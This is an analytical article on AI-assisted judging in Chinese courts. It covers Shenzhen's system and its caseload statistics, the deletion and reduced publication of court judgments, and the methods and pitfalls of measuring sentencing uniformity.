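Judges vary in how much they use the system. Many resisted it at first, but Liu told 第一财经 that most of those who tried it found it saved time and began using it often. One experienced company-law judge valued it because it did not lose details from a long file. Judges who handled small loans had little interest in it because their cases needed hardly any complicated reasoning. Others thought it did not work well on the hardest cases, although some company-law judges used it for those too.

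The official total does not show these differences. By January 2025 the system had played a part in 95 per cent of Shenzhen's civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025). But the system covers dozens of procedures, from filing to drafting, so that figure could include cases in which the judge wrote the whole judgment.

### What 744 cases per judge can mean

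The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court announced that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, as Zheng reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. This was an increase of about 50 per cent from the 2024 average of 495.

The starting point for the rise to 744 cases per judge is uncertain. At the beginning of 2025, China Daily reported that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge. From 600, the rise is only 24 per cent. The two sources may have counted cases or judges differently.

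The increase in cases resolved per judge may also partly reflect the shortage of judges that the software was meant to relieve. In the system's first three months, from July to September 2024, Shenzhen's courts resolved 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than before, while the number resolved per judge rose by 48.5 per cent, from 33 a month to 49. If both comparisons cover the same months, about 12 per cent fewer judges were sharing the work (1.31 ÷ 1.485 = 0.88).

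The mix of cases could also have changed. A wave of small-loan claims would quickly raise the average number of cases per judge because each claim takes little time, and judges found the system least useful in those cases. Longer hours or more help from assistants would also raise the average. Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases than the average for Guangdong province, but that comparison cannot isolate the software's effect either, because a big commercial city has different disputes from a small town.

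AI probably accounts for some of the gain. China Daily reported that the time needed to prepare a document had fallen from an hour to less than five minutes. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about four hours per case with 495 cases, and about two hours and 40 minutes with 744. Saving 55 minutes on one document would account for most of that difference. The remaining 25 minutes or so would have to come from other savings, longer hours or less attention to the case.

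The number of judgments issued cannot show whether judges paid less attention, because wrong judgments count as much as right ones. The number of successful appeals would be more informative, although people also accept bad judgments when an appeal costs too much. Better still, experienced judges could review a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

Senior Judge Fu Luqi told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the system had spotted discrepancies in loan agreements and prompted further questions, which helped to settle a long dispute in one hearing. But a success that the court chose to publicise does not show how often the system misses such problems or raises false ones.

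### From local trials to a national system

The SPC introduced its own model, the Faxin LLM, in November 2024. Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest developed it. It draws on published judgments, the Faxin legal database, selected cases and an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions. According to Sprick of the University of Cologne, it is marketed as having a "correct political orientation" and authoritative content.

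There is little public evidence of how well the Faxin model works. Sprick reports that other models did well at predicting criminal sentences on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, but much worse when they had to cite or apply particular articles of law. Newer models and systems that look up the law before answering may do better. Shenzhen's system looks up the law first, and Liu said that judges who used it reported hardly any invented legal provisions.

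Shenzhen's system is spreading too. According to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report from a Guizhou broadcaster, by September 2026 the SPC had built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform and was trying them in 23 courts across 11 provinces, with nationwide use to follow in stages. The Shenzhen system had by then assisted with more than 600,000 cases, and officials from 20 countries, including Brazil, Portugal and Singapore, had come to see it.

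The results may not apply to all courts, even within China. Liu pointed out that some courts in central and western cities have lighter workloads and less developed digital files, so they have less to gain from expensive computing. Liu still favours an official system because many judges already use commercial chatbots privately, and these can leak personal information or invent facts.

The SPC has become more openly cautious as the trials have grown. Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025) reported that one of its judges, Liu Guixiang, warned of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks in September 2025. In March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, warned about reliance on algorithms and also told the national legislature that AI must be developed steadily and prudently and remain "assistive", according to Caixin.

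By November 2026 the SPC was consulting on draft rules for AI-assisted judging. 最高人民法院's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the court's own account of two consultation meetings, lists Li Xueyao, the co-author of the Shenzhen study, and the legal scholar Zuo Weimin among the speakers. Participants agreed that courts must put the quality of judgments ahead of speed and not rush out systems for publicity. They also wanted court presidents and division heads to meet their duty to supervise judges. One suggestion was that the SPC should ask more frontline judges for their views on the rules.

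## What published judgments can and cannot show

Fieldwork on court software comes from a few cities, and most of the statistics come from the courts themselves. Published judgments cover the whole country, so they are the main evidence outsiders have on whether decisions have become more uniform. The software also uses these judgments as data, so missing judgments can distort both the software and the research that evaluates it.

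In 2021, "Automating Fairness?" warned about incomplete data, mainly judgments that courts had never uploaded. That summer, Chinese lawyers and social media users noticed that judgments already online were disappearing.

### How researchers detected the deletions

Liebman, Stern and Roberts, three of the 2021 article's four authors, studied the removals with Xiaohan Wu, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023) draws on their own copy of all 42 million cases that courts had made public between January 2014 and September 2018.

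They searched China Judgments Online in August 2020 and again in July 2021, and each time counted the cases decided from 2013 to 2018. Between the searches, the number of criminal judgments fell from 6,862,926 to 6,229,773, a loss of 633,153, or 9 per cent. Late uploads could only have raised the totals, and the civil total did rise by 0.8 per cent. The criminal count fell for all six years, so the deletions were not limited to the oldest cases. The true number of deletions was probably higher, because late uploads would have hidden some.

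ChinaFile cited a media report with a much larger figure, at least 11 million cases removed in three months of early 2021. But the number of cases of all types online from 2013 to 2018 was only about 530,000 lower in July 2021 than a year earlier, so most of the 11 million had presumably gone back online or dated from other years.

To find out which types of criminal cases had disappeared from the website, Liebman and colleagues compared it with their own copy for 2015 and 2016. They read more than 1,200 judgments, including random samples of up to 50 for each crime that had lost at least a third of its cases.

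### Why routine cases disappeared

"Picking quarrels and causing trouble" is a vague offence that the authorities sometimes use against dissidents. The researchers had copies of 45,872 such cases from 2015 and 2016, two of which were still on the website. But in their sample of 50 cases, only three involved petitioners or protests against the state, and most involved ordinary fights, assaults and damage to property.

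Liebman and colleagues call this "sensitivity contagion": a few sensitive cases lead officials to remove everything under the same heading, probably because that is easier than sorting the cases. Officials even removed judgments about other crimes if the text mentioned picking quarrels, often in a summary of the defendant's criminal record.

Other deletions seem to have protected the image of the courts and the state. Judgments on retaliation against witnesses described stabbings, which could discourage people from testifying. Cases of "intentionally revealing state secrets" mostly concerned cheating in national exams. Nearly all the cases of people impersonating soldiers also disappeared, perhaps because they made the army look bad or could have encouraged similar fraud.

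Officials probably decided nationally to remove whole categories of judgments, but some removals look like local decisions. Guangdong removed all 84 of its trial judgments for trafficking women or children, while Henan, which had the most such cases, kept them online.

The evidence that cases disappeared is much stronger than the evidence about why they disappeared. The pandemic prevented interviews, and the researchers did not know who had ordered the removals, so they inferred the motives from what the judgments contained.

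### The fall in publication since 2020

The SPC acknowledged in December 2023 that courts were also uploading fewer new judgments. The figures below for 2020 to 2023 come from its statement, translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024) and Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026).

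| Year | Judgments published online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 (to 22 December) | 5.1 million |
| 2024 (January to November) | more than 8.1 million |
| 2025 | almost 11 million |

Publication has partly recovered since 2023, but the 2025 figure is still less than 60 per cent of the peak. The new judgments may not be typical. In January 2024 the SPC promised to publish all rulings that could educate or warn the public, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop*. Rulings chosen because they are instructive are a poor sample for measuring what courts usually do.

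The decline was steepest in administrative cases, which include lawsuits against the government. In October 2023, Liebman and colleagues found 556,353 such cases from 2019 on the website but only 854 from 2022.

The SPC gave three reasons for publishing less: the site was hard to search, companies were copying its data in bulk, and publication had hurt some litigants. For example, employers had repeatedly turned away people whose labour disputes were online. The harm to litigants is a serious reason to hide names or withhold particular judgments, but it does not explain why nearly every case of one crime should disappear.

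Meanwhile, the courts were collecting a fuller record for themselves. In a leaked document dated November 2022, the SPC ordered all courts to upload their judgments to an internal database, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ma reported in the South China Morning Post that only court staff and police could use it. In 2024, the SPC also opened a public database of selected cases, which held 5,216 reference cases by December 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. The SPC chooses these cases as examples for judges to follow, so they can't show how much ordinary judgments vary.

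Some courts had also begun hiding judges' names in the judgments they did publish. In January 2026, Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* reported an order to end the practice. Without the names, researchers studying uniformity cannot compare judges within the same court.

### Who the gaps mislead

In a hypothetical example, a court sentences 1,000 people for the same kind of theft. It publishes 800 of the judgments, where the average sentence is 12 months, and withholds the other 200, where the average is 6 months. The true average is 10.8 months ((800 × 12 + 200 × 6) ÷ 1,000). A judge who gives 9 months is 1.8 months below the true average, but anyone using only the published judgments would calculate a difference of 3 months and overestimate the judge's leniency.

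The error could also affect a plea bargain. If a prosecutor offers to recommend 11 months, which is slightly more than the average defendant gets, a defence lawyer who has seen only the public cases will think the client is saving a month.

Researchers can estimate how many judgments are missing because courts number their cases in sequence. China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* compares the method to one statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If the public can see cases 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11, then four of the first 11 are missing, or about 0.6 for each visible case. The sequence therefore probably runs about 0.6 beyond 11, which rounds to a total of 12 cases. But the method can't recover the sentences in the missing cases, which a researcher would need to correct the average sentence from 12 months to 10.8.

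These errors mostly affect outsiders, because the courts' own tools could draw on the internal database instead, though it is unclear how much they do. According to Pekingnology's translation, that database lacks keywords and summaries. The SPC mainly wants to analyse it to inform policy and find signs of corruption, such as lawyers who win suspiciously often before particular judges, rather than to help judges look up cases.

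### Do similar cases get similar sentences?

Researchers examined this question using 5,839 robbery judgments and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021, all from China Judgments Online. They compared the cases in pairs, about 17 million for robbery alone. They scored each pair for similarity of facts and similarity of reasoning, using a measure of how close the words of two texts are in meaning. They then calculated the difference between the sentences imposed in each pair and used regression to test whether similar cases had similar outcomes.

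Judges were more consistent in their reasoning than in their sentences, so two similar cases could have equally sound reasoning and still end in different punishments. Complex cases had more consistent reasoning than simple ones but less consistent sentences. Mingyang Chen (2024), in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, found a similar split in 523 judgments. Cases with similar facts tended to have similar reasoning, but neither kind of similarity correlated significantly with the difference in sentences.

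These results suggest that Chinese courts had not achieved uniform sentencing, but comparing words is a rough way to find similar cases. A judge can describe thefts of 3,000 yuan and 300,000 yuan in almost the same language, and the difference in sentence would be proper. Judgments may also appear to share reasoning because they use the same stock phrases. As more courts draft judgments from templates, this measure will show more consistent reasoning even if judges decide cases as they did before.

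Deleted cases could affect the results too. Neither theft nor robbery was among the crimes that lost a third or more of their judgments. But a theft judgment was at risk of deletion if it mentioned an earlier conviction for picking quarrels. The deleted theft judgments may therefore involve an unusually high number of repeat offenders, who tend to receive longer sentences.

### What would show that AI made the difference

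Even if the sentences from 2018 to 2021 had been perfectly consistent, the software might have contributed little. The SPC required judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances, which they could do with an ordinary search engine. Close ties between institutions can also produce similar sentences. *Judges' gender and sentencing in China*, which covers district courts in two cities, reports negligible differences between male and female judges and attributes their similar decisions on imprisonment to the harmonious relationship among police, prosecutors and courts. Shanghai's judges accepted about three-quarters of prosecutors' AI-supported recommendations, so greater uniformity there could also come from the prosecutors.

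Judgments rarely show what influenced a judge. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2024) gave Chinese judges a realistic case to decide, along with statutes and earlier rulings. The judges spent more time on the rulings than on the statutes. The rulings seemed to have a significant influence on their decisions, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. Counting citations would therefore miss much of the effect of a tool that finds similar cases.

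A before-and-after comparison would be more informative if it included courts without the software. Suppose that sentences for similar thefts differ by an average of 5 months within each of two groups of courts. One group installs deviation warnings, and two years later its average difference has fallen to 3 months. The other group's has fallen to 4 months, perhaps because of new sentencing guidelines. The best estimate of the software's effect is then a reduction of 1 month, which is how much more the difference fell in the first group than in the second.

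This comparison works only if the two groups of courts would otherwise have changed in the same way. Courts that volunteer for new technology may have presidents who were already pressing judges to be consistent. As the SPC extends Shenzhen's system beyond the 23 trial courts, it could avoid this problem by choosing the next courts at random.

Researchers would also need to measure more than sentence length. A study of a different criminal justice reform compared pilot cities with others and found no broad reduction in sentence length. But courts in the pilot cities suspended a larger share of sentences for intentional injury, which makes a great difference to defendants.

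Changes in publication could distort even a well-designed comparison. Suppose that in the earlier theft example, the 800 sentences were all 12 months and the other 200 were all 6. While the court publishes everything, readers can see that a fifth of defendants get half the usual sentence. If the court starts withholding those 200 in the year it installs the software, its sentences will look identical, although judges are sentencing as before. This is a real danger because courts sharply cut publication in the same years that they expanded their use of AI. A researcher with access to the internal database could avoid this problem.

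### When a statistical control misleads

Researchers often try to make a comparison fairer by controlling for other differences between cases, which means comparing only cases that are alike in those respects. In *To Have or Not to Have in Chinese Courts*, Benjamin Chen (2025) summarises an article written with Xiaohan Yin about how this can go wrong. Their example is a study of whether Chinese courts favour wealthy litigants. Wealthy people are more likely to have lawyers, so a researcher might compare only people who have one.

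Controlling for legal representation can create an apparent bias, because some people hire lawyers when their cases are doubtful. Suppose 100 rich and 100 poor litigants bring one claim each, and half the claims in each group are strong. Strong claims win 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 40 per cent, whoever brings them and whether or not they have a lawyer. Both groups therefore win 60 per cent of their cases. Suppose also that the rich always hire lawyers, while the poor hire them only for weak claims. Among litigants with lawyers, the rich still win 60 per cent, but the poor win only 40 per cent. Comparing only these litigants suggests a bias of 20 percentage points, even though the courts treat both groups equally.

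Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when researchers select or adjust for something with two separate causes, which here are a litigant's wealth and the weakness of the claim.

Studies of court software that use only published judgments can mistake a difference in publication for a difference in sentencing, because publication can depend on both a court's technology and how unusual the judgment is. Suppose two courts have sentences that vary equally. One has software that uploads every judgment automatically, while staff at the other hold back any that look odd. The court with the software would appear less consistent on China Judgments Online because it had published its odd judgments.
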